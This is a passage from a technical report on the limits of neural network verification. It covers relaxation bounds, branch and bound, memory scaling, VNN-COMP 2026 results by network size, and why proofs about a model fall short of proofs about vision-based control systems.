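Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose the next layer of the example contains the neuron ReLU(2.5 − y). Since y never exceeds 2, the neuron's input is at least 0.5, so it is always on. CROWN proves only that y ≤ 3, so its lower bound for the input is −0.5. The verifier must treat the neuron as unstable, which adds another relaxation error and possibly another split.

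Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases to check. Larger networks therefore tend to be harder to verify, because they have more neurons that could be undecided and their looser bounds mean more splits are needed to settle each case.

Choosing splits well reduces the number of cases, but that number still grows exponentially. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, tried two levels of splits on 10 to 15 candidate neurons before choosing which to split. In the verifier Marabou, their scoring rule gave higher scores to splits that stabilised many other neurons in both halves, so five in each half scored better than nine in one and one in the other. On one set of 235 problems, the method raised the number solved from 30 to 47, but on some handwritten-digit networks it made almost no difference.

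Davis and colleagues also tested lookahead in α,β-CROWN, on networks of up to 31.6 million parameters. Lookahead gave an average speed-up of between 15% and 24% on problems that needed branch and bound, but the verifier solved at most one more problem per benchmark. If each undecided neuron doubles the work, a 20% saving in time offsets about a third of one undecided neuron.

### Limits of relaxations

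Some of the looseness is unavoidable, whatever the network's weights. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, studied points on a line, spaced 2 apart, with alternating labels. They proved that no ReLU network of any size can classify even three such points so that intervals prove every robustness claim up to the halfway marks between them. For networks with one hidden layer and nine or more points, intervals cannot prove robustness even within a radius of ½ around each point, although some of these networks are robust there.

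Linear bounds face a different limit. The upper line and the two extreme lower lines, 0 and s, enclose a triangle around the graph of a ReLU. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph (a region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points). Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of verifiers cannot produce tighter bounds than this triangle allows.

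They then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the triangle relaxation exactly on image classifiers, to see how far existing methods fell short of it. This only slightly increased the size of the input changes they could prove harmless. The smallest harmful changes found by an attack were still 1.5 to 5 times larger. The true limit lies between the two, so part of the gap may exist because the attack missed smaller harmful changes.

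The triangle relaxation also cannot give exact bounds for some very simple functions. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, proved that no ReLU network can compute the larger of two inputs and have exact triangle bounds on every box. For the obvious network, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. With only one input, however, every convex function made of straight pieces can be computed by some network with exact triangle bounds.

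This theorem rules out exact bounds but allows very close ones, although an engineer still has to find a network that has them. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for any continuous function and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds within that error.

### What tighter relaxations recover

The triangle bounds a neuron's output using only its total input, not the separate values that add up to it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a tighter relaxation of a single neuron that also uses those values. In the two-neuron example, x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without any splits.

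Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several neurons together and can be much tighter than single-neuron relaxations. But the exact region for a group of k unstable neurons may depend on as many as 2ᵏ on/off patterns, so verifiers have to keep the groups small or approximate the region.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that such relaxations would be incomplete even with unlimited computation on each layer. In one of their examples, the first layer can output (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the first layer can output. A layer-by-layer relaxation therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the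 output by a large enough constant makes the error as large as desired.

Mao and colleagues extended this result to relaxations that treat several layers together. Even a relaxation that covers 99% of the layers at a time is inexact for some networks, because extra layers that just copy their inputs can separate the two parts of the example. Only a relaxation of the whole network is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem.

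Combining joint relaxations with branch and bound restores completeness. Mao and colleagues proved that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more final cases than a single-neuron relaxation, if both split neurons in the worst possible order, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. However, each case takes longer to bound, so the total time may not fall.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, limited this extra computation by calculating joint bounds for only a few neurons, chosen by the rules verifiers use to pick splits. On fully connected networks for handwritten digits, their version of Marabou solved 49% more problems than the standard one and took 17% less time. However, these networks are far smaller than the largest ones in Davis and colleagues' tests.

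Cutting planes are extra inequalities that remove part of a relaxation without removing any counterexamples. Suppose branch and bound has proved that the property holds whenever neuron A is on and neuron B is off. If a and b represent the neurons' states, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", any remaining counterexample must satisfy a ≤ b. The verifier can add this inequality to other branches, which can shorten the search there.

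*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of α,β-CROWN by its developers, who use cuts of this kind. They also added a technique called Clip-and-Verify, which uses constraints to discard parts of a case already proved safe and to tighten the ranges of neurons. It more than halved both problem size and running time on one task, verifying functions that certify the stability of a control system.

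### Memory and additional hardware

Fast verifiers also need much more memory than the network itself. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs. The layer's weights occupy about 4 GB, but CROWN's peak memory use was 26.8 GB on one GPU, mostly because it also stores large matrices of coefficients. Splitting the weights and coefficients between two GPUs reduced the peak to 13.5 GB on each.

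Splitting the work this way made the bounds worse in deeper networks. Computing tight ranges for neurons inside the split layers would have required a lot of communication between the GPUs, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals there. They compared their bounds with those from ordinary CROWN on three digit classifiers with layers of 256 neurons. With two layers, the bounds were the same apart from rounding. With four, they differed by about 4 to 6, and with six, by about 750 to 790. All the bounds were still sound, but proving robustness requires showing that the correct class scores higher than every other class, and bounds that are off by hundreds are almost never tight enough to do that.

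Vorobyov and Ilyushin's other method, fully sharded data parallelism, splits each weight matrix across GPUs and assembles the full matrix only when it is needed to compute a layer. This does not change the arithmetic, and the bounds matched the single-GPU results bit for bit. For networks with layers at least 4,096 neurons wide, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%. With eight layers of 4,096 neurons, for example, it fell from 16.7 GB to 10.2 GB. With layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer, it barely fell.

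These savings disappeared in branch and bound. α,β-CROWN stores separate slopes for each unsolved case, so memory use depends on the number of cases as well as the number of neurons. For the six-layer digit classifier, the weights took up about 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Sharing the weights between GPUs saved no memory and added about 4 MB of overhead on each. For a larger image classifier with 95 MB of weights, the slopes needed more than 4 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes among GPUs. They used only two GPUs, so their results do not show how well either method works on a large cluster.

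More hardware can therefore help meet the memory and computing needs that grow polynomially. More memory can hold wider layers and larger batches of cases, and more processors can speed up CROWN's matrix multiplications. But running the same relaxation on more GPUs does not tighten it, as the bit-for-bit identical bounds illustrate. A verifier can use the extra computing power for tighter relaxations, though Mao and colleagues' theorem means that some networks will still need splits.

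Adding hardware helps least with the number of cases. If each undecided neuron doubles the work, a verifier with eight times as many GPUs, used perfectly, can handle only three more undecided neurons in the same time. With a thousand times as many GPUs, it can handle about ten more, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues gained by replacing linear programs with β multipliers.

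## How large a network can be verified today?

The best evidence comes from an annual competition in which research teams run their verifiers on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results that the organisers presented in July 2026. The largest network with successful proofs had 138 million parameters. But the winning verifier failed on 77 of 200 problems about networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters, so the size of network that can be verified depends heavily on what the verifier has to prove.

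### How the competition works

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related problems are grouped into a benchmark, whose time limits should total no more than six hours. The limit was 20 seconds per problem for a small sentence classifier and an average of 20 minutes for a large image classifier. Teams choose among rented machines of equal cost, and most chose one with a single GPU and 24 GB of GPU memory. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

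Thirteen verifiers competed on 30 benchmarks in 2026, compared with the seven verifiers and 25 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues reported for 2025. α,β-CROWN won both years. A new verifier, Vibecheck, came second in 2026, settling only 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN in the main track. Its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI system, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write it over two months.

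The benchmarks change from year to year, so comparing the two reports does not measure progress cleanly. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks give a rough idea of the longer trend. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, the runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

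A "proof" in the competition is weaker evidence than certification would require. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks this way, although its developer says its proofs are unsound because it estimates the range of outputs from samples. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

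### Results by size

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on 12 of the benchmarks, roughly in order of network size. "Undecided" means that the verifier timed out or gave no answer for any other reason.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | Stability in a region | 68 | 12 | 0 | 100% |
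| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Same class throughout a box | 418 | 662 | 0 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Rules for turn advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 | 62% |
| Aircraft component life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Robustness, monotonicity, output ranges | 45 | 17 | 0 | 100% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | Local robustness | 25 | 127 | 28 | 84% |
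| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Local robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 | 89% |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Output above or below a limit | 20 | 12 | 0 | 100% |
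| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Image matches the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 1 | 95% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Local robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Verification success does not decline steadily with network size. Across the 24 benchmarks of the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Of the 209 it did not settle, 207 involved networks with at least 784 inputs, and 77 involved vision transformers.

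These percentages depend on how difficult the proposers made each benchmark, so they do not show what share of all possible properties a verifier could prove. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could handle. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which an attack had found a counterexample. Other proposers chose properties that verifiers had a reasonable chance of settling, so a score of 100% can reflect easy problems as well as an easy network.

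### What the VGG16 proofs cover

VGG16 is an image classifier from 2014 that assigns photographs to 1,000 categories. Its 18 verification problems all concern small changes to individual photographs. Some allow only one pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change slightly.

Changing one pixel affects at most three of the 150,528 inputs, one for each colour, so the verifier only has to analyse a function of three variables. Most of the network's neurons barely change in value, and very few are likely to be unstable, so the proof can be simple even though the network is huge. α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 26 seconds on most of the problems. The last three took more than 17 minutes each, and every other verifier failed on two of them.

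These results show that bound propagation can run on VGG16, a network of 138 million parameters, and sometimes give useful bounds. Each proof covers only one photograph, so the results do not establish that VGG16 is generally robust, even to tiny changes.

In another benchmark, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters recognise indoor objects from a moving camera. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties, but they allowed the camera to move only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, which is negligible for any real robot.

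### Large networks with few inputs

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and their properties cover a whole square of inputs rather than the area around one point. PyRAT, which finished third overall, proved all 20 true properties in less than 20 seconds each.

If a network has only two inputs, a verifier can split the input square into smaller boxes until the bounds on the network's output are tight enough in each box. Halving both ranges ten times gives about a million boxes, which a GPU can process in large batches. For an image network with 3,072 inputs, halving every range just once would give more than 10⁹⁰⁰ boxes.

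The parameter count also overstates how complex these networks are. A lattice network combines a set of linear functions by taking minima and maxima, and the largest ones in the benchmark use 64 linear functions. With two inputs, each function needs three numbers, so 192 numbers and 64 lists of which functions to combine would describe the whole network. The benchmark's designer converted this structure into an ordinary fully connected network so that more verifiers could handle it, which filled the weight matrices with zeros.

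The image generators are less artificial. Each takes a requested distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that this estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems, although the networks have up to 68 million parameters and some contain transformers.

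Researchers have used the same technique to verify a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. They put an image generator in front of the controller, so that the combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the scene. Nine verifiers settled all 60 problems. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

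Collins Aerospace contributed the benchmark closest to a real certification project. The company has also worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on formal methods for machine learning. The benchmark's three networks estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component, such as a bearing or a pump, from a series of sensor readings. They differ in filter count and input length, and have from 60,000 to 262,000 parameters.

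The properties resemble real requirements. One kind requires the estimate to stay stable when some readings are off by 5% to 40%, another requires it to move in the right direction when the readings shift, and a third requires it to stay in an expected range. Seven verifiers settled all 62 problems. PyRAT took 0.3 to 1.3 seconds per proof, so network size made little practical difference over this range. But the robustness properties let only 2 to 16 of the several hundred inputs vary, so the benchmark does not show how running time would grow if all the sensors could be wrong at once.

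### Widening a network while the task stays the same

Comparing results across benchmarks mixes the effect of network size with other differences between the benchmarks. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University made a cleaner comparison by training six image classifiers for robustness, in three pairs that each had an ordinary and a wider version of the same seven-layer design. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

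| Images and permitted change per pixel | Version | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Ordinary | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

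In the first pair, the wide network classified more images correctly, but its certified accuracy was almost six percentage points lower. It may not be less robust, however. If both networks were in fact robust on every image where verification timed out, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the ordinary one on 72.6%. Nobody can currently prove that the wide network is more robust, and a certification authority needs evidence, so the ordinary network would still be the stronger candidate for certification.

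In the second pair, the wider network did not have more undecided cases. Both of those networks were trained to withstand changes four times as large, which probably pushed training harder towards weights that keep the bounds tight. Training for larger changes also lowered accuracy by more than 25 points. Widening a network can therefore double the number of undecided cases or leave it unchanged, depending on its training.

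### A logistics model with 105.8 million parameters

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, report running a verifier on a much larger model, with 105.8 million parameters. The model plans the movement of jigs, the frames that hold large aircraft parts carried by Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. It assigns up to 821 jigs to flights, racks and production schedules. The verifier proved the property for 4 of 10 sample problems and found counterexamples for the other 6, taking 2.6 seconds on average.

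The program first spends up to ten seconds searching for a counterexample with attacks. If it finds none, it computes bounds with the CROWN family of methods. It reports success when the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class, across all inputs within 0.05 of the original. The test is sound if the bounds are, but it proves only local robustness.

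Deshmukh and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee that the model keeps satisfying its constraints when delays or demand change by up to 5%. The test does not establish this, because the property it checks leaves out the constraints, including the weight and volume limits of each flight. A model could keep the same plan for every nearby input even if that plan overloads an aircraft. It is also unclear what "the true class" means for a model with 8,210 outputs, ten possible actions for each of 821 jigs.

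Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. At the usual 32 bits per parameter, the weights alone would take about 423 MB, but the reported peak memory use is 380 MB. A 16-bit model would fit, but CROWN normally needs far more memory than the weights. More strangely, for one small network tested on handwritten digits, the share of images verified rises from 18% when each pixel may change by 0.01 to 78% when it may change by 0.08. Every change allowed in the first case is also allowed in the second, so robustness cannot rise as the limit grows. Random sampling could not explain a gap that large with 512 images per test.

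The four Beluga proofs are therefore weak evidence about how far verification scales. At best, they confirm the VGG16 result that a bound-propagation program can process a network of this size and sometimes prove robustness around a single input.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks of similar size because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, then apply exponentials and a division. A relaxation has to enclose each of these steps, and the errors add up.

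Researchers had to simplify the competition's two vision transformers a great deal. The networks have two or three layers, with three attention heads in each. Their designers also replaced the usual normalisation layers, which divide by a quantity computed from the current input, with layers that compute a fixed linear function after training. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The property allows each pixel to change by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file, and α,β-CROWN still left 77 of 200 problems undecided with a limit of 100 seconds per problem.

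The verifier ACT reported proofs of all 200, taking about a second for each. This could be a breakthrough, but it needs checking. The benchmark contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, so it cannot reveal whether a verifier is reporting false proofs, as its designers acknowledge. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The 123 proofs by α,β-CROWN are a safer guide to what can be verified today.

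The competition has a text benchmark with two classifiers for chatbots. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other screens medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies. α,β-CROWN proved 418 properties and refuted 662, but these properties concern only the small network. Each covers a box that contains the number lists for a sentence and some rewordings of it. Nobody proved that other rewordings with the same meaning also fall inside the box, because that would require a proof about the language model.

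Some researchers seek probabilistic guarantees instead. Deshmukh and colleagues point to BEAVER, a 2025 tool that explores the texts a language model can generate and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the output satisfies a constraint. These bounds can be useful, but they are weaker than a proof that no permitted input leads to a failure.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the competition's vision transformers, and developers have since released larger models. Even if hardware could store the bounds for such a model, they would probably be far too loose to prove anything useful about its behaviour over a wide range of prompts.

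### Better predictors than parameter count

The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters. The ReluSplitter benchmark tests this almost directly by rewriting networks so that they compute exactly the same functions but have more unstable neurons. This makes a property harder to prove without changing whether it is true. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 problems in the benchmark, which include the original networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved only 28 of the 96 true properties.

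Even the number of neurons that can be either on or off is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Another benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks, much like the constructions used to prove that verification is NP-hard. These networks have up to 100 inputs and 700 hidden neurons, hundreds of which can be on or off. α,β-CROWN still solved all 100 problems, because modern solvers can easily handle random formulas of this size. The difficulty depends on how many neurons the verifier has to split into on and off cases before the rest of the problem becomes easy.

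The size of the input set strongly affects the number of unstable neurons. SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 true properties about malware classifiers with 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters, but only 161 of 418 about the sentence classifiers, which have 4,000 parameters. The drone controller, with 275 parameters, was harder still. Its properties cover a whole region of the drone's possible states, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of them.

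The type of nonlinearity also matters. The traffic-sign networks use a function that jumps between −1 and 1, so a tiny change in a neuron's input can flip its output. No verifier proved any property of these networks, though few of the properties may have been true. Verifiers can sometimes handle smooth functions. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 problems on an electricity-grid benchmark whose networks include sines, cosines and sigmoids. Most other verifiers did much worse, so the choice of tool can matter as much as the choice of network.

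How a network is trained can change the verification result even when its size stays the same. Deshmukh and colleagues trained small networks of about 191,000 parameters on CIFAR-10 and allowed each pixel to change by 0.004, or about 1/255. The verified share was 13% after ordinary training and 80% after adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately altered images. Training on interval bounds gave only 10%, but that network was trained to withstand changes a quarter as large, so the result can't be fairly compared with that of adversarial training. The exact figures also need confirmation because the paper's other results have problems.

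To judge whether a proof is feasible, an engineer should start with the property and the input set. A single run of bound propagation shows how many neurons are unstable across that set and how far the bounds are from what the requirement needs. The run usually takes seconds or minutes, and it is a much better guide to the chances of a full proof than the parameter count.

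## Why is a proof about the model not yet a proof about the system?

A verifier proves that whenever a network's inputs lie in one specified set, its outputs lie in another. A safety requirement is about an aircraft or a car, so engineers still have to translate it into a statement about the network's inputs and outputs, show that it holds as the network and the machine affect each other over time, and show that the program on board computes the same function as the one in the proof. Larger models make some of this harder, but several of the problems are just as serious for a small network.

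### From the runway to the pixels

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a small aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A fixed formula, −0.74p − 0.44θ, turns these estimates into a steering angle. The edges of the runway are 10 metres from the centreline, so the requirement to stay on the runway is simply that p stays between −10 and 10.

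But the network receives an 8-by-16 greyscale image, made up of 128 brightness values, rather than p. To state a property, engineers need a set X that contains every image the camera might take from a given position. If X were every possible grid of 128 values, it would include random noise, for which no steering angle is right, and the property would almost certainly be false. To define X properly, engineers would have to describe everything that looks like a runway in terms of pixels.

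Katz, Corso and colleagues avoided this by putting an image generator in front of the controller, so that X becomes a simple box of positions, headings and two numbers for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. They trained the generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed the smallest and largest steering angle for each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it stays on the runway. If the error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft is near the centreline within 16 seconds.

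Adding the generator makes the network to be verified much larger. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), the generator has four hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 232,000 parameters, whereas the controller's last hidden layers have only 8 neurons each. Most of the verifier's work therefore goes into a network that will never be on the aircraft. Even this generator is a compromise, since it imitates a convolutional one with 2.76 million parameters and the original camera images were 200-by-360 colour pictures.

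Katz, Corso and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could make, to check how many real images the generator leaves out of the proof. A second generator, trained differently, did much worse because it missed large parts of the centreline dashes. A proof that used it would have looked equally convincing but covered fewer situations. The researchers also narrowed the range of the two variation inputs because images near the ends of the range had flaws. That was reasonable, but it means whoever builds the generator partly decides what the proof covers. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway.

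*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), a more recent study of emergency braking, shows how the size of each part affects the proof. In the study, a car approaches a stationary obstacle and estimates the distance from a 32-by-32 camera image. With an existing colour-image generator of 3.86 million parameters, the verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100, a large data-centre GPU. The researchers replaced it with a generator of 29,000 parameters that reproduced unseen frames more faithfully, and settled more than 80% of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed in 550 GPU-hours. The smaller generator's extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions the proof covers.

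The size of the network that processes the images also affected how much could be proved. In about 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe for a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, 55 for an attention network of 112,000, and 10 for an attention network of 1.73 million. The largest network was the hardest to verify but also the most accurate, with an average error of 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the other two.

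A small generator can therefore be both easier to verify and more accurate, but neither advantage closes the gap between generated images and real ones. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it on simulated frames. Making the controller smaller would not provide that guarantee.

### Requirements that nobody can define

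The generator approach works for taxiing and braking because a few numbers determine the right answer. Recognising a pedestrian, like recognising a stop sign, does not suit this approach, because no short list of numbers fed into a generator could describe every pedestrian in every posture, coat and light. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls it unrealistic to prove that a deep network performs such a task correctly.

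Local robustness is therefore the usual substitute. It also suits the tools, since most handle only small regions around a fixed input, as Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*.

Local robustness is very little evidence that a classifier is right, since a classifier that gives the same answer to every image is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy rules that classifier out, but it covers only images close to those in the test set. If the camera's exposure rises by 10%, a pixel with a brightness of 200 out of 255 goes up to 220, a change of 20 steps. Robustness proofs for colour images commonly allow between 1 and 8 steps, so they don't cover this ordinary change. They also don't cover a slight sideways movement of the camera if the scene has sharp edges. The operational design domain of a car includes rain, dusk and dirty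 lenses, and the regions around a finite set of photographs cover almost none of it.

Robustness proofs also do not establish a failure rate. Suppose engineers drew 10,000 images at random from real driving and proved the network correct and robust on every one. This would be far better than current results, since the best of the six classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained had a certified accuracy of 66%. The true error rate on new images could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A camera that takes 20 frames a second produces 72,000 an hour, so the network could misread about 20 frames every hour. If every misread frame caused an accident, a limit of one accident in a billion hours would allow only one error in 72 trillion frames. Most errors would be harmless, but robustness proofs do not show which ones.

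The figure of 3 in 10,000 comes entirely from the random sampling. The proofs would improve on it only if new images often fell inside the regions already checked, and the exposure example suggests that they rarely would.

Model size is mostly not the cause of the specification gap, because the task would be just as undefined for a network with 100 neurons. The two tend to occur together, though, because tasks that nobody can define usually need large models. A smaller pedestrian detector would make each robustness proof easier to compute, but the proof still wouldn't show that the detector meets the requirement.

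### Feedback between the network and the machine

When a requirement has a mathematical form, it usually concerns a period of time. Each steering command moves the aircraft, which changes the next image and therefore the next command. Closed-loop verification follows this cycle with sets of states instead of single states. The verifier starts with all permitted initial states, bounds the commands the network could give, and uses the equations of motion to compute a set containing every possible next state. It then repeats these steps from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

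The set of possible states computed at each step is slightly too large, and the next step starts from that set, so the error can grow. Suppose a controller outputs u = −x and the machine's next x is x + 0.5u. Each step halves x, so if x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. A verifier that stores only ranges records that x and u both lie between −1 and 1, but not that u is always −x. Its next range for x is therefore −1.5 to 1.5, and after ten steps it is about −58 to 58.

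Keeping u as a formula in x avoids this, because x + 0.5(−x) is exactly 0.5x. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, apply the idea to neural controllers by treating all the time steps as one large network, with a copy of the controller for each step. A larger controller therefore adds neurons at every step. A controller with 200 neurons that acts 50 times becomes a problem with 10,000 neurons, any of which may be unstable. They call scalability the central obstacle in the field.

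Splitting cases helps, as it does for a single network. The program in *Closing the Loop* can also split the set of states partway through the period. This made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states into the same number of cases. Another option is to work backward from a collision to find which states could lead to it. On an older greyscale version of the braking problem, Akinwande and colleagues proved 6,536 cells safe, and 3,774 of those proofs needed this backward analysis. The whole problem took 1,043 GPU-hours for a system with two state variables.

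### Results for neural controllers in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools on closed-loop problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks. The table shows seven of them, leaving out collision avoidance, pendulums and some others.

| Task | Hidden neurons | State variables | Control steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
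| Adaptive cruise control | 100 | 6 | 50 | Four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3 seconds |
| Steering a simple car model | 500 | 4 | 50 | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 seconds |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 192 | 6 | 30 | Three tools proved it, in 3 to 7 seconds |
| Quadrotor altitude | 192 | 12 | 50 | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 128 | 4 | 30 | Two tools proved it, in 135 and 412 seconds |
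| Robot navigation, robust training | 128 | 4 | 30 | Four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 512 | 4 | 40 | No tool proved it |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | At most 1,000 | 4 | 500 | One tool proved it, for a smaller set of initial states |

Neuron count explains little of this. The two navigation controllers have the same design, but the tool CORA needed 412 seconds for the one trained on single points and 2 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states. The docking controller is about as large as the car controller, which three tools handled easily, but CORA's developers found that their bounds for docking exploded over time even though simulations looked stable. The organisers attribute the difficulty to the requirement, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. Another tool, JuliaReach, could prove the requirement after halving the range of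 initial speeds.

The organisers suspect that the pole on a cart is hard to verify because its control steps are so frequent. CORA succeeded only after cutting each initial range to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original set.

All of these networks are tiny, however, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Verifiers have proved properties of a 138-million-parameter image classifier, but only in isolation. The results don't show how well closed-loop proofs would work with larger controllers, and there is reason to expect difficulty because the verifier must account for every neuron at every time step. Progress has also been slow. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach became much faster on several.

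The equations of motion are another assumption. Three tools proved that a controller for a single pendulum meets its requirement when it updates 20 times a second. The fourth, immrax, modeled the same network and pendulum as if the controller updated continuously, and found that the requirement fails. A proof with the wrong timing would not show that the real machine meets its requirement, whatever the size of the network.

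### Real numbers and floating-point code

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round nearly every result, usually to 32 bits, and the order of the operations affects the rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with the function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of the sigmoid. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994, because the computer rounds the denominator up. A proof that the output never falls would therefore hold for exact arithmetic but not for the program.

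An error of 0.00000006 rarely matters by itself. If a proof leaves a wide enough margin, the property still holds despite rounding. But the possible error grows with the size of the network. When a neuron adds n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error can reach roughly n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the products' absolute values. That is about 3 parts per million for 50 inputs and about 250 parts per million for 4,096. Later layers can amplify the error further. A proof has to allow for these worst cases, although actual errors are usually much smaller.

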